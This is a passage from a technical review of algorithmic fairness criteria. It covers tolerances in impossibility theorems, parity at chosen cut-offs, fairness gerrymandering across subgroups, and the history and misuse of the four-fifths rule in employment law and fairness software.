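| Group B, higher precision | 40% | 75% | 30% | 15.6% |

In the last row, group B differs from group A by 5 points in precision and 2.7 points in false positive rate, and the false negative rates are equal. All three criteria hold within 5 points, although the base rates still differ by 10 points and the tool is far from perfect.

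Kleinberg's team also proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it allows a lot. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or reoffenders have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

For ε = 0.05, f(ε) is about 0.32, so two groups whose base rates differ by less than 32 percentage points can satisfy the theorem even with a poor predictor. In the COMPAS data, the base rates differ by 12 points, so the theorem rules out nothing until ε falls to about 0.012.

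Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a sharper result. For a score that is exactly calibrated, their equations reduce to

base-rate gap × (e₁ + e₀) = weighted average of the two balance gaps

Here e₁ is the amount by which reoffenders' average score falls short of 1, and e₀ is the average score of non-reoffenders. The sum is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a score that simply assigns everyone their group's base rate. If the groups' base rates differ by 12 points, the sum must be at most 0.42 to keep both balance gaps within 5 points.

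COMPAS falls far short of that. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 65%. The most favourable calibrated score with that accuracy would correctly give about 30% of people a score of 0 or 1 and give everyone else 0.5. Its errors would still sum to about 0.7, leaving a balance gap of at least 8 points. A five-point margin is therefore too small for a calibrated score of this quality.

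Relaxing calibration as well makes the criteria compatible, but it can also make them meaningless. Suppose the base rates in two groups are 30% and 40%, and a court gives every defendant a score of 0.35. The score is within five percentage points of the true rate in each group, and both balance gaps are zero because everyone gets the same score. This constant predictor meets all three conditions within five points, yet the judge learns nothing from it about any defendant. A constant score can meet the conditions in this way whenever the base-rate gap is no more than twice the margin.

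Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict in a similar way. For yes/no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola's bound is

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ (gap in acceptance rates + larger gap in error rates) / base-rate gap

The left side measures how well the decisions separate the two classes. If each gap can be up to five points, that measure can be at most 0.5 when the base rates differ by 20 points. When they differ by 10 points, the limit is 1, which any model meets. Bargh (2026) therefore advises developers to examine the base rates before they enforce demographic parity (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*).

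### The evidence from five datasets

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Andrew Bell and colleagues argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, so the impossibility results matter less than people suppose. They first counted the combinations of precision, false positive rate and false negative rate that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in both groups, using steps of one percentage point. The count rose from 3,640 with no margin, all for groups with equal base rates, to 199,314 with a ten-point margin. With a five-point margin, they found many solutions for base-rate gaps of up to about 20 points, especially when the base rates were near 50%.

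These are possible sets of rates, and many describe bad models. At the five-point margin, 7,554 combinations had a precision below 25%, compared with 10,007 in the top quarter of the range. A second calculation, with accuracy in place of precision, makes the problem plainer. For a margin γ and a base-rate gap Δ, the share of all pairs of error rates that qualify is

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

With a margin of 5 points, this gives 75% for a 20-point gap and 100% for a 10-point gap. A model that is wrong about everyone qualifies, since its error rates and accuracy are the same in both groups. If many models qualify, the criteria can be met, but they also exclude little.

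In more demanding experiments on real data, Bell and colleagues used records of Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes, and respondents to an American census survey. They paired prediction tasks with sensitive attributes such as sex or race, which gave 32 combinations. For each combination, an optimisation program looked for a list of k people, about 70% of them true positives, that met all three criteria without losing precision.

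It found such a list for every value of k in 15 of the 32 cases and for some values in another 14. The other three cases had no solution. Shorter lists made the criteria easier to satisfy, which the researchers consider good news for public programmes with few places to offer.

In these experiments, Bell and colleagues required each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times a reference group's, rather than within five points of it. They explain in an appendix that false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% would pass a five-point margin, which practitioners would probably not want. The worked example above narrowly fails their test if group A is the reference, because 15.6/12.9 is 1.21, but passes if group B is the reference.

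The ratio test also helps to explain the failures. Predicting Ukrainian language exam results by sex had no solution, even though the base rates, 4.3% and 10.7%, were only 6.4 points apart. Predicting long commutes by race had solutions for a wide range of k despite a gap of 20.6 points, because all the base rates were between 48% and 70%. One group's base rate was at least 2.4 times another's in the three failed cases, but never much more than twice another's in the other 29.

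For short lists, the criterion on false negative rates rules out very little. Suppose two groups of 1,000 students each include 500 who need tutoring, and a school has 100 places, 70 of which go to students who need them. If all 70 are in the first group, the false negative rates are 86% and 100%. Their ratio is within the permitted range, even though nobody who needs tutoring in the second group gets it. Only the other two criteria would block this list.

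The main limit is that the program chose people using their known outcomes. This showed that a fair list exists, but a school or bank has to predict outcomes. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that produces such a list. They also used only samples of the larger datasets, and are unsure how well their rule of thumb (a five-point margin and base-rate gaps of 10 or sometimes 20 points) will generalise. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) nevertheless cites the experiments as evidence that impossibility theorems often overstate practical trade-offs, and gives the number of datasets as 18.

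### What five points leave of each criterion

In the worked example, the relaxed criteria still serve much of their purpose. Equal precision is meant to let a judge interpret a flag the same way for everyone. With precision of 70% and 75%, a flag is wrong 30% of the time in group A and 25% of the time in group B, so a careful judge would still trust it slightly more for group B. Equal false positive rates are meant to protect people who will not reoffend. Before the change, these people were 56% more likely to be flagged in group B than in group A, and afterwards they are 21% more likely.

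In Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing, if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference between the groups' non-reoffenders is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds a year in prison, the average difference is 26 days with the original gap of 7.1 points and about 10 days with the reduced gap. But each person flagged serves the full extra year, so even with the reduced gap, 27 more of every 1,000 non-reoffenders serve it in group B than in the other group.

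How a developer reaches the margin also matters. The equation does not guarantee that a better model for group B exists. Raising precision there from 70% to 75% without missing more reoffenders means removing 27 of the 120 wrong flags, which usually takes better data. The developer could instead make the tool worse for group A. If precision there falls to 65%, group A's false positive rate rises to 16.2%, within four points of group B's unchanged 20%. All three criteria again hold within five points, but the only effect on people is that 23 more non-reoffenders in group A are flagged.

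Experiments by Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that this is a practical concern. Using data on incomes and criminal defendants, they searched for the most informative decisions that gave the groups exactly equal error rates. Any loss of predictive power fell on the group that was easier to predict, while the other group did no worse than under the best cut-off rule for that group alone.

Meeting three criteria also leaves others unmet. In the improved example, the tool flags 30% of group A and 37% of group B, so it fails demographic parity at the same five-point margin. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of such criteria can certify that two different groups are treated alike, and that allowing a tolerance does not change this when the groups differ enough overall. They recommend choosing criteria to suit the setting, such as equal error rates in criminal justice and equal selection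 rates in hiring.

### When the rates are small

Suppose a tool predicts a rare violent offence, with base rates of 1% in one group and 4% in the other. Its precision is 50% and its false negative rate is 30% in both groups. By Chouldechova's equation, the false positive rates are 0.7% and 2.9%, a gap of 2.2 points, so the tool already meets all three criteria within five points. Yet a person who will never commit the offence is four times as likely to be flagged in the second group as in the first.

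The criteria still conflict in this case, but the gap falls entirely within the margin, so the relaxed requirement has no effect. With a million people in each group, that gap means about 21,000 additional wrong flags.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio as its measure, and a limit on the ratio makes the conflict visible again but harder to resolve. If precision and false negative rates stay equal across the two groups, the false positive rates must differ by a factor of about four. Reducing that factor to 1.2 would require very different precision or false negative rates in the two groups.

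### A proposed tolerance for criminal justice

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a simpler use of a margin. They would minimise a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a tolerance τ of each other, and they give five percent as an example. They claim that adjusting τ ensures that some model complies and that the looser constraint permits greater accuracy. The paper reports no experiments.

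The second claim is correct, since a looser constraint can never make the best permitted model worse. The first needs qualifying, because exact equality is always possible. For example, a model that flags every defendant has a false negative rate of zero in every group. This model is also the best one under the objective as Wu and colleagues write it, because the formula counts only false negatives. Adding a penalty for false positives would fix this, and their discussion of accuracy suggests that they intend one.

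Even with that repair, the constraint would not address ProPublica's complaint. In the original example, both groups have a false negative rate of 30%, so the tool satisfies the proposal with τ = 0 even though its false positive rates are 12.9% and 20%. The proposal avoids the impossibility theorems by dropping the criteria that conflict with the one it keeps.

Wu and colleagues themselves raise what they call a "fundamental critique". A developer often knows in advance which group will do worse. In their lending example, a five-point tolerance on false negatives lets the bank turn down creditworthy applicants more often if they are Black. Using the tolerance in the other direction would favour Black applicants and could bring a legal challenge. The limit is the same whichever group does worse, but the most accurate model will usually leave the same group at a disadvantage.

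### Doubts about the base rates

All these calculations depend on the recorded base rates being accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that the COMPAS data record who was rearrested, and that no reliable data exist on who reoffended. They argue that biased policing inflates the apparent difference in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants, so some of the accuracy that seems to be lost under a fairness constraint was only agreement with biased records.

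If they are right, the true conflict between the criteria may be milder than the 12-point gap suggests. But the false positive and false negative rates come from the same records, so a developer cannot conclude from a measured gap within five points that the real gap is also within five points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a case from hiring. Sariola and colleagues resampled the data until the groups had equal base rates, which removes the conflict, and the usual measures then appeared to show parity. When they used data from an audit study instead, an absolute disparity of about 10% remained.

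## What is lost when parity is required only at chosen cut-offs or for chosen groups?

A parity requirement that covers only certain cut-offs or groups places little or no limit on gaps elsewhere, even if it allows no gap where it applies. A bank can approve equal shares of two groups at today's cut-off and very unequal shares at next year's. It can also approve women and men at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, while rejecting every Black woman.

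### Exact parity at a few cut-offs

Under the localised demographic parity of Charpentier and colleagues, a bank chooses a few cut-offs and fixes the share of every group that must score at or below each one. For example, it might require exactly 60% of each group to score 60 or less. A variant leaves the share open and only requires each group to match the population as a whole. The variant allows a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same score, but the fixed version rules it out because such a model cannot put exactly 60% of a group at or below a cut-off.

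The pay-transparency rules that Charpentier and colleagues cite in support require employers to report median and quartile figures, not to equalise them. The rules are better evidence that medians and quartiles are worth measuring than that equality at those points is enough.

Requiring parity only at chosen cut-offs also has a technical advantage over distance-based penalties, which are sensitive to extreme scores and to changes of scale. The requirement counts only which side of a cut-off each person is on, so an extreme score has no more influence than any other. Converting scores from dollars to logarithms makes no difference either, as long as the cut-off is converted too.

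The method starts from an ordinary model and adjusts its scores. For a person in group s whose original score is f*, it chooses the new score y, from a grid of K allowed values, that minimises

π_s · (y − f*)² + the sum of λ_{s,m} over all cut-offs z_m with y ≤ z_m

Here π_s is the group's share of the population. Each λ_{s,m} is a penalty for scoring at or below a cut-off, or a reward if it is negative. The developer finds these penalties by solving a convex problem on a second sample. That sample needs people's characteristics and groups but not their true outcomes, since parity doesn't depend on outcomes. The method also requires each person's group when it makes a prediction.

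Suppose the formula has a single cut-off at 60 and applies a penalty λ to members of group B who score at or below it. Raising someone from f* to just above 60 avoids the penalty but adds about π_B · (60 − f*)² to the error term. The method therefore takes every member of group B whose f* is within √(λ/π_B) below the cut-off and gives them all the same score, the first grid value above 60. Other scores change only by rounding to the grid.

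### What happens when the cut-off moves

This bunching makes the parity fragile. The bank originally accepted 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. Suppose it uses whole-number scores, accepts applicants who score above 60, and requires a 40% acceptance rate in each group. The method lowers the 10 accepted members of group A closest to the cut-off to exactly 60, and raises the 10 rejected members of group B closest to it to 61. If nobody else scores 60 or 61, the acceptance rates are as follows.

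| Bank accepts scores above | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 60 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 61 | 40% | 30% | 10 |

Moving the cut-off by one point in either direction brings back half of the original gap. Charpentier and colleagues warn that their adjustment can change rankings near the cut-offs and create discontinuities there. *AdapFair* (2024), which proposes a method for models that developers update over time, says that in ordinary models a small change in the threshold can also upset parity, and a threshold that gives parity in one dataset may not do so in another.

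Larger moves can expose larger disparities, even without any bunching. Suppose a different model gives two groups these scores.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 30 | 5 |
| 70–79 | 10 | 10 |
| 60–69 | 10 | 35 |
| 50–59 | 10 | 30 |
| 0–49 | 40 | 20 |

If the bank lends to everyone who scores at least 60, it accepts 50% of each group. If a recession then leads it to raise the cut-off to 70, it accepts 40% of group A and 15% of group B, although the model and the scores are the same. If it lowers the cut-off to 50 instead, it accepts 60% of group A and 80% of group B.

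A disparity may arise even if the bank keeps the same cut-off. If it reserves its lowest interest rate for scores of 80 or more, 30% of group A qualifies and only 5% of group B. The two groups are still equally likely to get a loan, but there is a large disparity in what they pay for it.

Exact parity at one cut-off limits the gap at others, but only loosely. Suppose both groups have 50% above one cut-off and 25% above a higher one. At any cut-off in between, each group's share lies between 25% and 50%, so the gap can be at most 25 percentage points. In general, the gap at any cut-off is no larger than the share of each group that falls between the two neighbouring cut-offs with parity. Parity at the median alone allows gaps of up to 50 points elsewhere, and parity at all three quartiles allows gaps of up to 25. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points everywhere requires parity at 19 cut-offs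 that divide each group into 20 equal parts.

### The guarantee and the experiments

Charpentier and colleagues prove a limit on how far the adjusted model can miss its targets in the whole population. With N people in the second sample, the largest miss at any cut-off in any group is on average at most

C · (√(1/N) + K²/N)

where C depends on the number of groups and the size of the smallest. The quality of the original model doesn't appear in the formula, so even a poor predictor can be brought to parity at the chosen points.

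The second term, an allowance for tied scores, can make the limit meaningless. By default, the experiments use a grid of K = 201 values. For Communities and Crime, the second sample has about 400 communities, so K²/N is about 101, while no miss can exceed 1. Unless C is below about 0.01, the limit guarantees nothing. Setting K to the cube root of N, as the paper suggests, would allow only about seven different predictions with that sample. Using 201 values under that rule would require about 8 million people. The evidence for parity in this experiment therefore has to come from measurement.

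The main simulation has 4,000 people in two equally likely groups and is repeated 30 times. Before the researchers cap all values at 100, members of group B have expected outcomes 15 to 65 points higher than otherwise identical members of group A, and about 32 points higher on average. The researchers fit a decision tree, then require 25%, 50% and 75% of each group's predictions to fall at or below three cut-offs, respectively. The three cut-offs are the quartiles of the predictions for everyone, for group A or for group B.

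All three versions are meant to give exact parity at three points, but they change different people's predictions. Using group A's quartiles leaves group A's predictions almost unchanged and moves group B's the whole way. This is also less accurate. If two groups of equal size have predictions that differ by a constant g, moving one group's predictions all the way adds g²/2 to the average squared error, while moving both halfway adds g²/4.

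In the simulation, the method substantially reduced the disparity at the chosen cut-offs and preserved much of the original pattern elsewhere. Matching the full distributions made the groups overlap almost completely but distorted the predictions more. Results were similar on the Communities and Crime dataset, with communities grouped by their proportion of African-American residents. The simulation also tracked the largest gap at any cut-off, which shows how much disparity remains outside the chosen points. It measured lost accuracy as the distance from the original model's predictions, not as the error against true outcomes.

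### Parity at every cut-off

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* instead requires parity at every cut-off, a condition it calls strong demographic parity. If a model achieves this, an institution can move its cut-off without creating a gap between groups.

The paper's experiments compare several ways of pursuing parity. One method, based on the work of Hardt and colleagues, adds a constant to all the scores in a group to equalise acceptance rates at a cut-off of 0.5. Two others train a model with constraints, one at a single cut-off and the other at 21. The paper's own method penalises the Wasserstein distance between each group's scores and a common distribution. The table shows the disparity averaged over all cut-offs and summed over pairs of groups, so it can exceed 1.

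| Dataset | No requirement | Constant added | Constraint at 1 cut-off | Constraints at 21 cut-offs | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.806 | 1.058 | 0.166 | 0.203 | 0.044 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.610 | 1.057 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.050 |
| Communities and Crime | 7.649 | 2.679 | 2.003 | 1.628 | 0.039 |
| German Credit | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

On Bank Marketing, adding a constant reduced the disparity at the 0.5 cut-off from 0.135 to 0.018 but increased the overall disparity by 73%. A developer who checked only that cut-off would have reported a large improvement. The overall disparity rose because this crude adjustment shifts every score in a group to correct the acceptance rate at one cut-off. A method that changes only the scores of people near the cut-off would not have this effect.

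Adding cut-offs did not reliably help either. Compared with the model with one constraint, the model with 21 had less overall disparity on two datasets and more on the other two. Both methods replaced the true acceptance rates with a surrogate and allowed some slack, so neither enforced exact parity at its chosen cut-offs.

The Wasserstein penalty came close to parity everywhere, but it greatly increased the error rate on some datasets. On Communities and Crime, where the task was to identify the 30% of communities with the most violent crime, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 31.3%, about the same as the 30% from labelling every community low-crime. On German Credit, the error rate also reached that of a constant predictor. On Adult, it rose from 14.2% to 19.9%, compared with about 24% for a constant predictor, so that model was still useful. The researchers chose their settings for the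 lowest disparity, and a weaker penalty might have preserved more accuracy.

*Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) acknowledges that exact parity at every cut-off is almost never achievable when usefulness also matters, and proposes a test for an approximate version.

### Parity over a range of ranks

He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, propose a compromise called partial fairness. They argue that disputes arise mainly near the admission threshold, because a school will admit the strongest applicants and reject the weakest regardless. They therefore require parity only within a range, such as between the top 20% and the top 40% of each group.

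The range refers to ranks within each group, not to scores. The title of the published version, *Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints* (2026), makes this clearer. The strong form of the requirement is that people in the chosen range have the same distribution of scores in every group. The weak form compares only the share of them who score above one decision threshold.

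The weak form is easiest to understand through acceptance rates. Let the range run from the top α to the top β of each group, and let clip(P) be a group's acceptance rate P, raised to α if it is lower and reduced to β if it is higher. A result in the paper then amounts to the condition

|clip(P_A) − clip(P_B)| ≤ κ · (β − α)

where κ is the chosen tolerance. For a range from 5% to 30%, acceptance rates of 10% and 25% differ by 15 points and fail any strict tolerance. But rates of 35% and 90% both clip to 30%, so they pass with κ = 0 despite a gap of 55 points. The strong form doesn't close this loophole. The top 30% of both groups can have identical scores while most of the remaining members of one group score just above the threshold and most of those in the other score below it.

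He and colleagues recommend a range that includes the historical acceptance rate, or the baseline model's rate if there is no history. Among such ranges, they suggest the one where the baseline model is least fair. Including the rate matters because if the new model's overall acceptance rate lies strictly inside the range and κ is zero, the two groups must have equal acceptance rates. Two unequal rates could pass only if both were at or above β, or both at or below α, and the overall rate would then also be at or beyond that limit. The protection can disappear if retraining or a change of policy moves the overall rate outside the range, so the developer has to check the new model's rate as well as the old one.

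The researchers compared their method with four alternatives on Adult, Bank Marketing and law school data. For the strong form, their models were more accurate than the others at every level of partial fairness. For the weak form, they were more accurate at every level on the law school data, but only at high levels of fairness on the other two datasets. The comparison favours the new method because three of the four alternatives constrained other fairness measures, while the researchers judged all of them on parity within the range.

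Developers can also apply requirements that depend on the true outcome only at chosen points. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) compares people in the same outcome class, such as borrowers who would repay, and requires the groups to match at a few chosen error rates. A bank can then choose the points that correspond to the risks it is willing to take.

### Fairness gerrymandering

A requirement can also be too narrow in the groups it covers. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 applicants of each kind, the results are:

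| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model rejects every Black woman and every white man, but it accepts men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates. Separate audits of race and sex would therefore each find perfect demographic parity. If half of each of the four subgroups would repay, the model also satisfies equality of opportunity for race and for sex.

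Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. With four subgroups of equal size, parity for race and for sex requires only that Black men have the same acceptance rate as white women, and Black women the same rate as white men. Those two rates can differ by any amount, so training can produce whatever difference improves accuracy, even if nobody intends it.

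The obvious remedy is to compare the subgroups directly. This is easy for two attributes, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes/no attribute. Eighteen attributes give 262,144 combinations, about 131 for every record in Communities and Crime. A developer can't demand parity for every possible set of people either, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum of attributes above some limit. For every such subgroup they require

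(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

In the example, each subgroup is 25% of the population, and its acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by 50 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives 0.125, so the problem shows up at any smaller γ.

Multiplying by the subgroup's size weakens the protection for small subgroups. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate of a subgroup that makes up 25% of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 4 percentage points, but that of a subgroup that makes up 5% can differ by 20. For a subgroup of 1%, the requirement allows any acceptance rate. Woodworth and colleagues warned about this weakness in requirements stated as shares of all applicants. Kearns and colleagues accept it because a sample contains too few members of a very small subgroup to measure its acceptance rate reliably. A developer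 who wants to protect a particular small group therefore has to name it and collect more data about it.

### Finding the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns and colleagues show that looking for an unfairly treated subgroup is closely related to an ordinary prediction problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, neither race nor sex alone predicts the decisions better than a coin toss. But the rule "accept if the applicant is a Black man" matches the decisions for three of the four subgroups, or 75% of applicants. A rule that predicts better than guessing identifies a subgroup whose acceptance rate is far from the average.

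This link means that no efficient method is likely to find the worst subgroup in every possible dataset. But developers routinely get good results on prediction problems that are hard in theory, and the same tools work for audits.

The training method is a repeated game between two algorithms:

1. The learner finds the model with the lowest combined total of prediction error and penalties for unfair treatment of subgroups.
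2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and adds a penalty for it.
3. The learner responds to all the penalties so far, and the process repeats.

The result is a random mixture of the models from all rounds. In their first experiment, Kearns and colleagues used the Communities and Crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, such as the racial make-up of a town and of its police force. They tried to equalise false positive rates across every subgroup that a weighted sum of these attributes could define, and found models that did so approximately and still made useful predictions. They measured this on the training data.

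*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested the method more widely. Models constrained only on individual attributes had substantial subgroup unfairness. The subgroup method usually converged quickly and greatly improved fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also reports that reweighting the data, adversarial training and adjusting a finished model's outputs all frequently satisfy requirements for single attributes while leaving large gaps for combinations of attributes.

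### Narrow and exact, or broad and loose?

Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen cut-offs can hide disparities elsewhere, and that a company could use their method for superficial compliance. They recommend four safeguards:

- Report the chosen cut-offs and shares, and test how the results change with other choices.
- Check other measures too, including error rates, the extremes of the distribution and subgroups.
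- Document how the developer collects and protects data on sensitive attributes.
- Monitor the model after deployment for new disparities.

Testing at alternative cut-offs is the most useful protection against a moved cut-off, provided the alternatives include ones the institution might adopt. In the recession example, a test at 70 would have revealed the 25-point gap before the bank changed its policy. Monitoring would have found it only after the bank had turned people away. A bank that plans to change its cut-off should therefore repeat the test first.

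A narrow requirement is more meaningful than a broad, loose one when a score has a single use and the cut-off is stable. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another reach a scholarship programme's fixed pass mark. Allowing a gap of 20 percentage points at every cut-off would change nothing if the gap is no larger elsewhere, whereas exact parity at the pass mark would change who receives a scholarship. Gaps at cut-offs that nobody uses do little harm. But a credit score that many lenders use with different cut-offs, or that also determines interest rates, needs a limit on the gap across the whole range of scores. A lender can combine the two approaches by allowing only a very small gap at its current cut-off and a moderate one everywhere else.

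A developer with enough data to measure every combination of attributes such as race and sex should usually prefer approximate parity across the combinations to exact parity for each attribute separately. If the acceptance rates of all four combinations of race and sex are within 5 points of one another, the rates for men and women must also be within 5 points, because each is an average of the subgroup rates. The same is true for race. Exact parity for race and sex separately can allow a 100-point gap between subgroups. Covering every cut-off is less urgent, because an unused cut-off affects no one until the institution adopts it, whereas every subgroup is already subject to the model's decisions.

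## What happened when the law's four-fifths rule became a fairness target?

The best-known tolerance for unequal acceptance rates is a ratio of 0.8, meaning no group's rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's. American officials devised it in the 1970s to help decide which employers to investigate. Computer scientists later used it to define discrimination, and then as a constraint for training models. In 2026 the federal government began to withdraw the guidelines that contain it.

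### A shortcut for investigators

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the ban to an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Court held that such requirements can be illegal even if the employer does not intend to discriminate, a principle lawyers call disparate impact.

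Enforcement agencies then needed a way to tell which differences deserved their attention. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the four-fifths figure to guidance California issued in 1972 and found no official justification for it. According to one account, the drafters wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have run one. One camp favored a ratio of 70% and another favored 90%. The drafters settled on 80% as a first check, with significance tests to follow only if an employer failed it.

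By 1974 the federal office that oversaw government contractors was using the ratio to trigger closer review. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), put it into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year at the time, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, said publicly that it had to choose among them.

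Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one. If a procedure has adverse impact, the employer must do a validation study to show that it predicts or reflects job performance, which is technical and often expensive. Otherwise, no study is needed.

The official questions and answers on the Guidelines describe the four-fifths rule as "not intended as a legal definition". A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. The agencies also recognised that recruitment affects the ratio. An employer who encourages many more women to apply may accept a smaller share of them than before, while one who discourages all but the strongest women may accept a larger share.

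### What courts ask instead

A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately excludes a group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. The selection-rate ratio is relevant only to the first step, and courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive even there, as Raghavan and Kim show in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

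The Supreme Court called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb in 1988. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court wrote that judges should not treat it as "generally decisive". Other courts have found ratios below 0.8 unpersuasive when few people applied, and an employer can still be found liable when the ratio is above 0.8.

Courts rely more on significance tests, such as the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, than on the four-fifths rule. These tests give the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups had the same prospects. If that probability is below a conventional level, often 5%, the difference is statistically significant. For large samples, the 5% level corresponds to a gap of about two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance difference.

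Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants from each of two groups and accepts 90% of one and 75% of the other. The ratio is 0.75/0.90 = 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. To test the gap, pool the groups to get an overall acceptance rate of 82.5%. Then

standard error = √(0.825 × 0.175 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)) ≈ 0.012

The gap of 0.15 is 12.5 standard errors, so chance is not a credible explanation. If both groups had been selected at the higher rate, 300 more people would have received a place.

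Now suppose an employer hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.67, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule. But drawing five of the 20 names at random would produce a 3–2 split about 70% of the time. A 3–2 split is also the closest to even that five hires can get, so this employer would have failed whomever it hired.

The table adds two cases in which the tests also give different answers.

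| Applicants per group | Acceptance rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% and 75% | 0.83 | Pass | 12.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Fail | 0.5 | No |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Fail | 1.6 | No |
| 20,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | Pass | 2.0 | Yes |

Raghavan and Kim use the second and third rows to show why sample size matters. They are right that the disparity is more meaningful with 100 applicants per group, but it is still not statistically significant by the usual standard. The same rates would become significant at about 145 applicants per group.

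A significance test can also mislead. With 10 applicants per group, even acceptance rates of 50% and 10% do not differ significantly under Fisher's exact test, so a small employer could discriminate heavily without failing the test. With 20,000 per group, a one-point difference is significant, but few people would consider it serious. Courts therefore consider both the size of a difference and its significance, but they have no fixed formula for combining them.

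They also have to decide whom to compare. In Watkins and Chen's example, the share of women among firefighters who serve Brooklyn could be compared with women's share of the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population.

### How the rule became a definition

In 2015 Feldman and colleagues published a method for detecting and removing disparate impact from data. They defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

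P(favorable outcome | minority group) / P(favorable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), an earlier version of the Watkins and Chen paper, reconstructs the changes that lead from the Guidelines to this formula.

| | Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Metric (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a low ratio | Agencies generally treat it as evidence | The data have disparate impact |
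| Decisions covered | Employment | Any decision with a favorable outcome |
| Groups compared | Each race, sex and ethnic group | Two groups |
| Basis for comparison | The group with the highest rate | The majority group |

The first change matters most in law because it removes the rest of the legal process. Under the formula, an employer with a ratio of 0.79 has discriminated even if the selection procedure is essential to the job.

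The last two changes can alter the result. Suppose a company accepts 50% of the majority group, 60% of a second group and 42% of a third. Under the Guidelines, the third group's ratio is 42/60 = 0.70, which calls for a closer look. Compared with the majority, its ratio is 42/50 = 0.84, which passes. Because the formula allows only two groups, the developer might also merge the second and third. If those are equal in size, their combined rate is 51% and the ratio is 1.02, which hides the third group's disadvantage.

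Software spread the four-fifths threshold further. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. Audit-AI, an open-source tool, described 0.80 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Aequitas, also open-source, applied the same limits to other measures, including false positive rates, and reported that a model within those limits had passed its audit. Two commercial tools used the threshold in finance, although the federal fair-lending regulations do not mention it.

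Aequitas treats any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. Since 1.25 is 1/0.8, the result does not depend on which group's rate is the numerator. The 2022 paper's formula gives the upper limit as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5 and presumably a mistake.

Of the seven, only Fairlearn suggested no threshold. Even so, Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% figure from IBM's AI Fairness 360 instead.

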